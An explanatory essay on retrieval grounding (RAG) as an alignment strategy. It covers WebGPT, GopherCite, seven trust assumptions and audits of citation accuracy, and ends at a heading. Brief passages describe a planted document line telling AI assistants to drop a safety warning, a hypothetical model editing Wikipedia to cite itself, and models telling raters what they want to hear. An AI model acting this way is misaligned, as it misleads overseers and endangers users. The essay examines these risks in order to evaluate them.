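# Retrieval Grounding as an Alignment Strategy and the Trust It Assumes

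## What does it mean to ground a model's answers in retrieved documents?

Retrieval grounding means having a language model answer from documents that software fetches when someone asks a question. A search program first looks through a collection of documents (the corpus), picks out a few passages and passes them to the model along with the question. The answer usually includes citations to those documents. The usual name for this arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without retrieval, a chatbot answers from what its model learned in training.

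AI developers have promoted grounding as a way to make models more honest and easier to check and control. But a grounded answer deserves belief only if certain conditions, called trust assumptions, hold. For example, the documents must be correct, and the search must have found the relevant ones. Many of these assumptions concern people and systems that the reader never encounters.

The practice is now routine. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Chatbots, however, search the web for only a small share of their replies. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched the web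 in about 6% of its replies and Claude in just under 3%, with the other two in between. Those totals combine older and recent conversations, and the monthly share rose on all four platforms, sharply on Grok and DeepSeek in early 2026.

### Memory in the weights and memory in documents

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which gave RAG its name, calls this store parametric memory. The paper describes it as hard to revise or extend and says it gives little insight into why a model produced a given answer. It also sometimes leads to "hallucinations", fluent statements with no basis in fact. To address these problems, Lewis, Perez and colleagues joined a text generator with 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, a second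 memory that people can read and edit.

In one experiment on the second memory, the researchers listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders using a 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the documents alone made the difference. The method is attractive because replacing the documents can update the system's answers without retraining, but it also lets anyone who can plant a document in the corpus try to change an answer.

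The model still draws on its parametric memory, however. On real Google queries, the system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When Lewis and colleagues had it write about Hemingway's novels, the passage that mentioned a title influenced the title's first word but had less influence on the rest, which the generator could complete from its weights without retrieval. A grounded answer is therefore a mix of retrieved and memorized content, and its wording doesn't show which parts came from which source.

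### From document to answer

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its staff, and a nurse asks it for the maximum daily adult dose of a painkiller called melovadine. The hospital, the drug and all figures about them are fictional, but most deployed systems use some version of the steps that follow.

Somebody first has to collect the documents. In this example, the hospital's pharmacy uploads its formulary (the list of approved drugs and dosing rules), clinical guidelines, leaflets and newsletters. The 2019 edition of the formulary is still in the folder because nobody deleted it. Whoever is allowed to add and remove files controls this step.

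Software then splits each document into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. Passage size is a compromise, because a long passage can bury its central point and a short one can lose its sense (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The developer who builds the assistant can usually set the size but may well accept the vendor's default. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for a service that searches uploaded files, gives a default of 800 tokens (word fragments), with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages. OpenAI scheduled that interface for closure in August 2026, but its *Vector Stores* reference lists the same default. Splitting can also remove context. The hospital's old formulary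 has its date on the cover, so the passage about melovadine has no date.

Next, a program called an encoder turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second encoder does the same to the question. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per vector and scored each passage *p* against the question *q* by their inner product:

sim(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*₇₆₈*p*₇₆₈

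To score a passage, the software multiplies each number in the question's vector by the number in the same position in the passage's vector, then adds up the results. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with (2, 0, 1) for the nurse's question, (3, 1, 1) for a passage on dosing and (0, 4, 1) for the canteen menu. The dosing passage scores 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 and the menu scores 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the software can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance and encode only the question when it arrives.

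The encoders learn their numbers from examples. Training raises the score of a passage that answers a question relative to the scores of passages that do not. A question can then be matched with a passage that has a similar meaning but different words, such as a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and a passage about the "villain Sauron". On the set of Google queries, the method put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for the standard keyword method, but it still missed for roughly one question in five. The formula measures only how well a passage fits the question and has no term for accuracy or age, so a superseded dosing rule can score as high as the current one.

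The retriever, the component that does this ranking, keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages and drops the rest. Karpukhin and colleagues typically kept 20 to 100. Many current systems combine vector scores with keyword matching, then have a second model re-rank the shortlist more carefully. The companies that supply the encoder and the ranker control most of this step. In OpenAI's file search, the company picks the ranker unless the developer overrides it, and up to 20 passages go through. The default minimum score is zero, so barely relevant passages can go through too. The hospital's assistant keeps five:

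| Rank | File | Written | Text of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | formulary_final.pdf | 2019 | Melovadine: adults, maximum daily dose 4,000 mg. |
| 2 | formulary_2026.pdf | 2026 | Melovadine: adults, no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. |
| 3 | renal_dosing.pdf | 2025 | In severe kidney disease, limit melovadine to 1,500 mg a day. |
| 4 | ward_leaflet.docx | 2024 | Give melovadine with food, at least six hours between doses. |
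| 5 | pharmacy_news.docx | 2026 | Melovadine tablets now come in blister packs. |

The outdated passage comes first because its wording is closest to the nurse's.

What happens to the five passages has changed since 2020. In one version of the original system, the generator worked out how likely an answer *y* to a question *x* was under each retrieved passage *z* separately, and then combined the results:

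P(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ P(*z* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sum runs over the top *k* passages. The first factor comes from the retrieval score, so higher-ranked passages count for more, by an amount anyone can calculate. Software today usually takes the simpler approach of pasting all the passages into a single prompt, so how much each one counts depends on the model's inner workings.

For the nurse's question, the prompt contains only the developer's instructions (such as "answer only from the passages and cite them"), the five passages with their file names, and the question. The model does not receive the table's "Written" column, the name of whoever uploaded each file, or any of the thousands of passages that ranked sixth or lower. The developer controls the prompt template and could add dates if someone had recorded them.

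The model then generates the answer from the prompt and its parametric memory. Its maker controls this step through training. A capable model might report both figures and flag the conflict, helped by the "2026" in one file name. Suppose this one instead answers only that the maximum is 4,000 mg a day.

The last step is to cite sources. Systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite made citations part of the answer soon after the first RAG work, and chatbots now commonly show them as small numbered links. The nurse sees one sentence and a link to formulary_final.pdf. The passage with the lower limit was in the prompt but isn't shown on the screen. The interface's designers decide whether to show it. OpenAI lets developers request the full text of every retrieved passage, but the sample code in its documentation prints only the names of the cited files.

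### Three settings

How far anyone can vouch for the documents depends heavily on the kind of corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into six stages, from the external sources to the delivered response. These stages are much the same everywhere, but the people responsible for them differ.

The simplest setting is a closed, curated corpus, which a known party selects and then freezes. Examples are the Wikipedia copy in the original RAG system and a formulary that pharmacists check line by line before release. Outsiders cannot add to such a corpus, and an auditor could in principle read all of it. It can still contain errors, and Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual".

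An organisation's internal files are less orderly, because many employees write them and drafts and old editions remain alongside final versions. The nurse's assistant works with files like these, as do many commercial products. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, a Google platform that connects AI agents to company systems. A single collection in OpenAI's service can hold up to 100 million files, far more than any staff could review. Access control, the rules on who may read and who may change each document, matters here in a way it does not for a frozen public corpus.

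Live web search is the most open setting. The assistant acts as an agent, writing its own queries, reading the results and searching again. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT issued about three queries per prompt when it searched and got back 43 web addresses on average, while Claude issued about two and got back 17. Later queries in a series tended to be more specific, adding a date, a place or a name. The user typically sees only a handful of citations. Each platform's search engine chooses the candidate pages, and each page's publisher controls its text and can change it at any time.

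Models differ even in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their developer interfaces, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Such a gap comes partly from the operator's standing instructions and partly from the model. To separate the two, the researchers swapped instructions between OpenAI models. The model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat itself searched on only 140, so the model mattered more than the instructions.

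A web page can also reach a model's answer through either retrieval or training. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's server logs, distinguishes three kinds of program: those that fetch a page while a user waits for an answer, those that build search indexes, and those that gather training data. The first two serve retrieval, while the third feeds the model's parametric memory, where the text may persist after the publisher has corrected the page.

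### Truthful and honest

The claim that grounding makes models more honest conflates honesty with truthfulness, which *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system asserts only what it believes. For example, a sincere but misinformed speaker is honest without being truthful.

Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, while checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly for that reason, and partly because a system rewarded only for honesty could satisfy the rule by coming to believe a falsehood it gains from saying. Since no system can always be right, they ask only that it avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements it could feasibly have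 recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

Retrieval adds a third relation, between the statement and its source. The hospital assistant's answer of 4,000 mg matches its citation word for word, but it is false. Whether it is also dishonest depends on what, if anything, the model believed about melovadine. The answer was arguably negligent, because the current limit was in the same prompt. If the search had returned only the 2019 edition, the model would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Evans and colleagues would probably not fault it in that case, since they regard errors caused by misleading sources as likely not negligent. The nurse would still have received the wrong number, but the mistake would have been the pharmacy's, for leaving the old file in the folder.

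## Why was retrieval proposed as a way to make models honest and controllable?

The alignment case for retrieval began with a problem about human raters. To align a model, or get it to behave as people intend, developers commonly show raters two of its answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) pointed out a weakness in this method: it assumes people can evaluate the model's work accurately. That becomes less likely as models take on harder tasks, and a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. Raters who can't tell that a fluent answer is false may rate it highly, and training then makes such answers more common.

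Retrieval could make the rater's job easier. If an answer comes with passages from its sources, the rater can check whether the passages support it instead of researching whether it is true. OpenAI tried this with WebGPT in 2021, and DeepMind with GopherCite in 2022. Both companies have long since replaced the underlying models, but developers still promote grounding with much the same arguments. Both teams were also frank about what they had taken on trust.

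### WebGPT's text browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It replied with a single command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, or find a phrase on the page. Software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. In the paper's example, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts, and the model has already run a search, clicked on a bird-watching site, quoted from it and gone back to the results.

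The quote command mattered most for alignment. To use it, the model wrote out a passage, and if that passage appeared on the page, the software saved it as a reference along with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model had to write its answer from a prompt that contained only the question and the saved references.

GPT-3 could not use such a browser, so the researchers hired 56 contractors to teach it. The contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they answered questions themselves with a more convenient version of the same browser, and the model learned to imitate them. They also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, most of them written by the model. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, for a total of roughly 5,000 hours. Five people supplied about half of the data. The researchers used the comparisons to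 train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The strongest version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

For each comparison, raters had to judge how trustworthy the references were and then mark how well the references supported each claim in the answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would have been "difficult and subjective". They expected better feedback this way because it is much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether an arbitrary claim is true, and because it is easier to write clear rules for the first task, so raters agree more often. Even so, two raters agreed on only 73% of comparisons, with half credit when one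 of them called a tie. The researchers also had to decide what makes a source trustworthy, and they didn't expect everyone to accept their rules.

### What WebGPT achieved

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A separate group of raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the forum's highest-voted ones 69% of the time. The researchers removed the citations for this second test, so raters can't have preferred WebGPT's answers because they looked well referenced.

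WebGPT was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. GPT-3 without the browser did worse on both measures, and people did better.

Nakano and colleagues explained the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of falsehood. A model trained on human writing will repeat human misconceptions because its training rewards repeating them. It will also make things up when it fails to reproduce what it has read. The researchers believed WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions because it favoured reliable sources, which they attributed to Bing's filtering and to the instructions they gave. On this account, part of the gain in truthfulness came from Microsoft's search engine.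 WebGPT still gave some false answers. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

The evidence on invented facts was weaker. The researchers did not test directly whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. They inferred that it did from earlier research on retrieval and from raters' judgment that WebGPT was about as accurate as the demonstrators. This gap is awkward for a project meant to help people detect falsehoods, although the raters' difficulty was also the reason for the project.

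### Practice for aligning stronger models

None of this required a worry about future AI, since a more accurate chatbot is a better product. But two alignment researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, came up with the idea for WebGPT. Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four joint leaders, later described a longer-term motive in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

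Hilton proposed building language models that are useful, as capable as their rivals, and rarely guilty of "negligent falsehoods", a term defined by Evans and colleagues. A negligent falsehood is a clear example of misalignment because the model could have avoided it, whereas an ordinary mistake may only show that the model didn't know. Hilton argued that removing these falsehoods resembles aligning AGI because the system handles almost any subject, rare failures matter, and simply training on what human raters approve of will eventually stop being good enough. Work on this easier problem would therefore produce methods and experienced people for aligning AGI. As a rough target, Hilton suggested that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehood, and that nine in ten AI researchers should fail to elicit one within ten exchanges.

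Retrieval had a supporting role in this plan. Hilton classed it as a capability, which by itself makes a model more useful but not more aligned. Hilton said it nonetheless "opened the door" to better evaluation because raters could use the references. In an interview with the science writer Chris Patrick, published as *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton placed WebGPT under scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people judge AI output they could not easily evaluate unaided. "I think most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice," Hilton said. Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a conversational version of WebGPT, which, according to the interview, eventually became ChatGPT.

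Hilton also described how a much stronger model, if trained to give answers that convince the rater, might edit a Wikipedia page and then cite it. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send searches and follow links. But the whole approach depends on evidence that exists independently of the system it is supposed to check. Nakano and colleagues already saw a milder form of the problem, since their training rewarded references that raters would find convincing even when these misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Both they and Hilton looked to debate as a remedy, in which models find evidence for and against a claim so that a person can weigh the two.

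Another concern was that this research would teach AI systems to act on the outside world, when it might be safer to keep them isolated. Hilton thought the concern deserved attention but found the case for it weak. Hilton argued that a highly capable system could do harm with very little access, so only severe restrictions would improve safety, and those would have serious drawbacks. Hilton preferred to discover risky behaviour early, while little was at stake. This approach depends on having time to act on what the early systems reveal, and Hilton did say the research looked best if transformative AI was some 10 to 40 years away and arrived gradually.

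OpenAI officially adopted the same reasoning. Its 2022 statement listed the browsing model among its efforts to train AI that helps people evaluate AI, along with a model that criticised its own work. People found 50% more flaws in that model's output when they could see its criticisms. For the browsing model, OpenAI reported only that people already preferred its answers to human-written ones on simple questions. That preference reflects the quality of the answers but doesn't show how much the quotes and links helped people catch false ones.

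### GopherCite's quotations

DeepMind's GopherCite, introduced in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), dealt more directly with the link between a claim and its evidence. The system, built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, passed the user's question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and produced a short claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it. To prevent misquotation, the software restricted the quotation to text that appeared word for word in the document. Without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time, even after training on the format.

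The *GopherCite* announcement (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows the intended benefit with a question about how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Plain Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but 1936 was made up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia sentence that names 1932 and 1980, so a reader could quickly confirm the answer.

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet one criterion but not the other. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that supported this claim. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible because it didn't explain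 why.

The model wrote its answer before it chose the quotation. With *c* for the retrieved documents, the paper expresses this as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) · P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The first factor is how likely the model is to give a certain answer after reading the question and the documents. The second is how likely it is to pick a certain quotation after giving that answer. The documents can influence both steps, but the formula does not require the answer to have come from the passage the model then quotes. Menick and colleagues said that their method did not try to guarantee this.

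GopherCite could also decline to answer. A reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs scored each candidate answer, the system kept the best of up to 64, and if even that one scored below a set threshold the user saw "I don't know". The results below count an answer as good if raters found it both plausible and supported:

| Questions | Good answers when it attempts all | Good answers when it declines about 30% |
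|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that people had typed into Google | 80% | 90% |
| Requests for explanations from Reddit | 67% | 80% |

Reference answers prepared by people scored 83.5% on the Google questions. The two tests had only 115 and 121 questions, and the scores for attempting every question are uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way.

In the first row, the system that always answers gives 80 good answers and 20 poor ones out of 100 questions. The cautious version attempts 70 and gives about 63 good answers and 7 poor ones, so it withholds 17 good answers to avoid 13 poor ones. A hospital might well accept that tradeoff for drug doses, because a nurse who reads "I don't know" can call the pharmacy.

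The threshold protects against only some errors, however. The reward model saw the quotation but not the rest of the document, so it could learn to recognise a quotation that failed to support the claim, but it had little evidence for detecting that a quotation was out of context or that the page was wrong. No other part of the system checked the pages. Menick and colleagues wrote that "our system trusts these sources" and that they "forward documents to the model no matter where they come from". They had considered a list of approved sources but decided that it would not be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover everything people ask about. Their tests also showed that a source can support a false answer, and they found no gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

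### Three claims that often travel together

On its *Knowledge Retrieval* page, OpenAI sells a kit for building document assistants under the slogan "Trusted answers, backed by your data". The slogan combines three separate claims about grounding, all of which AI companies currently make. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

One claim is that grounded models make fewer false statements. Google tells developers that connecting its Gemini models to Google Search will "reduce model hallucinations by basing responses on real-world information". A model that has the relevant text in its prompt doesn't need to rely on a vague or outdated memory. But this works only if the text is right. Google Cloud's *What is Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)?* tells customers that they need excellent search over "a curated knowledge base", and that if the passages are irrelevant, an answer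 could be "grounded but off-topic or incorrect".

Another claim is that grounded answers are easier to check, which could be true even if the model is often wrong. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, promises "the exact passages that support each claim, so you can verify answers". The software divides each document into sentences and returns Claude's answer with the cited sentences and their location. GopherCite offered something similar in 2022. Anthropic advises developers who extract data this way to confirm that every value has at least one citation, because the system doesn't guarantee it.

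The remaining claim, and the oldest of the three, is that grounded models are easier to control, because changing the documents changes the answers. Facebook AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), which announced the original RAG system, said that engineers could "control what RAG knows and doesn't know" without retraining it. Companies still advertise the saving. IBM's *What is retrieval augmented generation (RAG)?*, for example, says that firms can avoid high retraining costs. OpenAI makes a stronger claim to hospitals. Its help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare* says that the product can connect to a hospital's own files "so answers reflect your organization's approved policies". OpenAI (2026) was more careful when it launched the product in January, saying that responses "can incorporate" such policies. The difference matters to a hospital because a model that can take a policy into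 account may still not follow it.

This kind of control works whether or not the answers are true. When Lewis and colleagues swapped in an old copy of Wikipedia, the control worked and the answers were out of date. In the melovadine case, grounding likewise did not keep the nurse from receiving a false number. But the answer was easy to trace because it linked to the file behind it, and the pharmacy could probably correct it within minutes by deleting that file.

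### Seven things the case takes on trust

Even at its strongest, the case for retrieval depends on seven main assumptions about the documents, the software and the people involved. The systems' developers acknowledged several of them.

1. Sound documents exist in the corpus. Grounding can't supply a correct answer that nobody has written down. At the hospital, the pharmacists must have put the correct limit for melovadine into the 2026 formulary.

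2. The retriever shows the model a fair selection. The model can't weigh a passage that never reaches its prompt. The five passages for the nurse's question must therefore include the 3,000 mg limit, and the warning about kidney disease if the patient has it.

3. Documents come from where they seem to. A title or file name is only a label, and so is a developer's assurance: in Anthropic's sample code, the developer attaches the note "This is a trustworthy document" to a file, and the model receives that note along with the text. The passage at the top of the nurse's results already breaks this assumption, because it looks like the current formulary but comes from the 2019 edition.

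4. Only authorised people can read and change the documents. OpenAI lets a hospital's administrators set access by role in its healthcare product, but somebody has to set the roles correctly and keep them up to date. Only the pharmacy should be able to edit a dosing rule, and a question from a ward clerk should not bring up a colleague's sickness record.

5. The model treats documents as evidence and not as orders. Instructions and passages share one prompt, so the model has to keep their roles apart. If someone adds a line to the pharmacy newsletter telling AI assistants to leave out the kidney warning, the model must not obey it.

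6. Citations support the answer and reflect what the model used. These are two requirements, and GopherCite's raters checked only the first. The link under the nurse's answer must lead to a passage that gives the stated dose, and the model must have taken the dose from that passage instead of remembering a figure and finding a file to match.

7. Somebody checks. In its guidance to hospitals, OpenAI says that final decisions "always remain with the clinician", and it also warns that some of the journal articles its product cites require a subscription. Before giving the drug, the nurse would have to open formulary_final.pdf, turn back to the cover and notice the year.

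## Are grounded answers more accurate, and do the cited pages support them?

Models generally answer more questions correctly when they can search, although the gain depends heavily on the model and the questions. But most audits since 2023 that compared AI answers with the pages they cite have found that a large share of claims go beyond what those pages say or have no support in them.

### What search adds to accuracy

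The cleanest test of retrieval asks the same model the same questions with and without search. Google researchers did something close to this while building FACTS, a set of benchmarks for factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes how they took simple questions about obscure subjects and made them harder by replacing a name with a description. For example, a question about John Lennon's birthplace would become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it.

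Eight percentage points is a modest gain, but the questions were deliberately hard. An older result was more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking things up, cut one measure of hallucination in question answering from 14% to 6%.

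The published FACTS scores cover many more models, but each column below uses different questions, so the difference between two columns does not measure the effect of search.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search | Accurate when given the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
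| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The memory test has 2,104 short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all got wrong. The search test has 1,884 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer without searching. Some were included because a Gemini model had failed them even with search.

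The spread of scores still suggests that search helps most when a model's memory is poor. The 15 models on the leaderboard scored between 16% and 76% from memory, and between 60% and 84% with search. GPT-5 mini, for example, declined to answer 68% of the memory questions and was right on half of those it attempted. On the search questions, it declined 23% and was right on 88% of those it attempted.

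The last column shows how accurately models answered from a document they were given. Each model received a document of up to about 32,000 tokens and a request, such as for a summary, with instructions to use nothing else. A response counted as accurate only if the document supported every claim in it and it properly addressed the request. The right document was already in the prompt, so retrieval errors can't explain why the best model failed on about a quarter of the requests. The exact scores are uncertain because the two AI judges that marked the responses agreed with human raters only 76% and 72% of the time on a sample of 320.

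### Why a supported answer can be false

FACTS scores an answer by comparing it with a document, and most citation audits work the same way, so they cannot detect errors in the document itself. Menick and colleagues gave an early measure of how much this can matter when they tested DeepMind's GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They had people rate the same set of answers in two ways. In one, people saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

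GopherCite passed the support test on 59.3% of its answers and the truth test on 22.2%, so at least 37% of the answers passed when judged with their quotation but failed when judged without it. Raters found 96.9% of the answers informative, so most of the failures were false rather than vague.

One of the questions was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted Wikipedia's page on Red Bull, which gives the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". The page was correct about the slogan, and GopherCite quoted it exactly. Raters who compared the answer with the quotation found the same word in both and marked the answer as plausible and supported. But the answer was false, because the model had turned a statement about advertising into a statement about the drink. A check that looks for matching text can easily miss that change.

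GopherCite made the same kind of mistake when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do that. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. Their instructions mentioned truth, but their training had not covered metaphor, satire or fiction, so with clearer guidance they would probably have caught some of these cases.

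Menick and colleagues also identified a problem that guidance can't fix. A model that has to quote its evidence may find nothing to quote for a true answer, because few people would bother to write, for example, that Red Bull does not make wings grow. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because someone had published an article debunking the ten per cent myth. Other true statements have no single passage that supports them. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list the occupations of every president.

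A source can also support a claim without being suitable for the reader. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it suits the person's circumstances and what they intend to do. For example, a children's dosing guide could fully support a sentence about melovadine but be useless to a nurse treating an adult. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage behind it and the reliability of the source.

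### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that many later audits adopted or adapted. Citation recall is the share of statements whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system that cited many irrelevant pages alongside the relevant ones would have high recall but low precision.

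Every statement about the outside world counts towards recall, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Statements that a chatbot makes about itself don't count. For precision, a citation that supports only part of a sentence normally earns nothing. It does count if the sentence's citations support all of it when taken together and none of them does so alone, so that a system can combine facts from several pages without penalty. With *F* for the number of citations that give full support, *P* for the partial ones that count, and *N* for all the citations in the answer:

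citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

Suppose the fictional hospital's assistant gives the following four-sentence answer about melovadine:

| Sentence | Files cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Adults can have up to 3,000 mg in 24 hours. | formulary_2026.pdf | Full |
| Give it with food, and limit it to 1,500 mg a day in severe kidney disease. | ward_leaflet.docx, renal_dosing.pdf | Half from each file |
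| Patients over 70 also need the lower limit. | renal_dosing.pdf | None |
| It is safe to take with alcohol. | None | None |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the answer's four citations, one gives full support and two give partial support that counts, so precision is (1 + 2)/4, or 75%.

Suppose the assistant had written 4,000 mg in its opening sentence and cited the 2019 formulary. Recall would still be 50% and precision 75%, even though the answer would contain a dangerous dose. But the sentence about alcohol lowers recall whether or not it is true.

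### Audits of chatbots and search engines

The invented answer's scores are nearly the same as the averages for real systems in early 2023. Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four people judged the responses. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

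One response in the paper cites a NASA page for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured "the first direct image of an exoplanet" (a planet orbiting another star). The page reports only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet's existence for the first time. A reader who only glances at the link has no reason to doubt the claim, because the link works, NASA is an authoritative source and the page is about the right telescope.

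Liu and colleagues also found that responses people rated as more helpful tended to have less precise citations. The correlation was −0.96, but the audit compared only four systems. They suspected that some systems copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied text is usually well supported, but it may not answer the question.

Later audits concentrated on subjects where errors can cause serious harm. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions, using software called SourceCheckup to compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one claim that their sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly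 half its responses were not fully supported.

Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the responses were fully supported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

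An earlier version of the project, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), distinguished invented links from weak support. Models without web access produced valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its responses contained statements that its references did not support. The software's judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, so marking errors are unlikely to explain why so many responses fell short.

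News answers had similar faults. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in March 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a larger test with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

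*AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, published by the Association for International Broadcasting, reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, and most of the difference came from poor sourcing. The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were assessing how AI companies treat journalism, including their own. They also counted problems that Liu and colleagues did not, so the 45% isn't a citation score.

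### Research agents and longer reports

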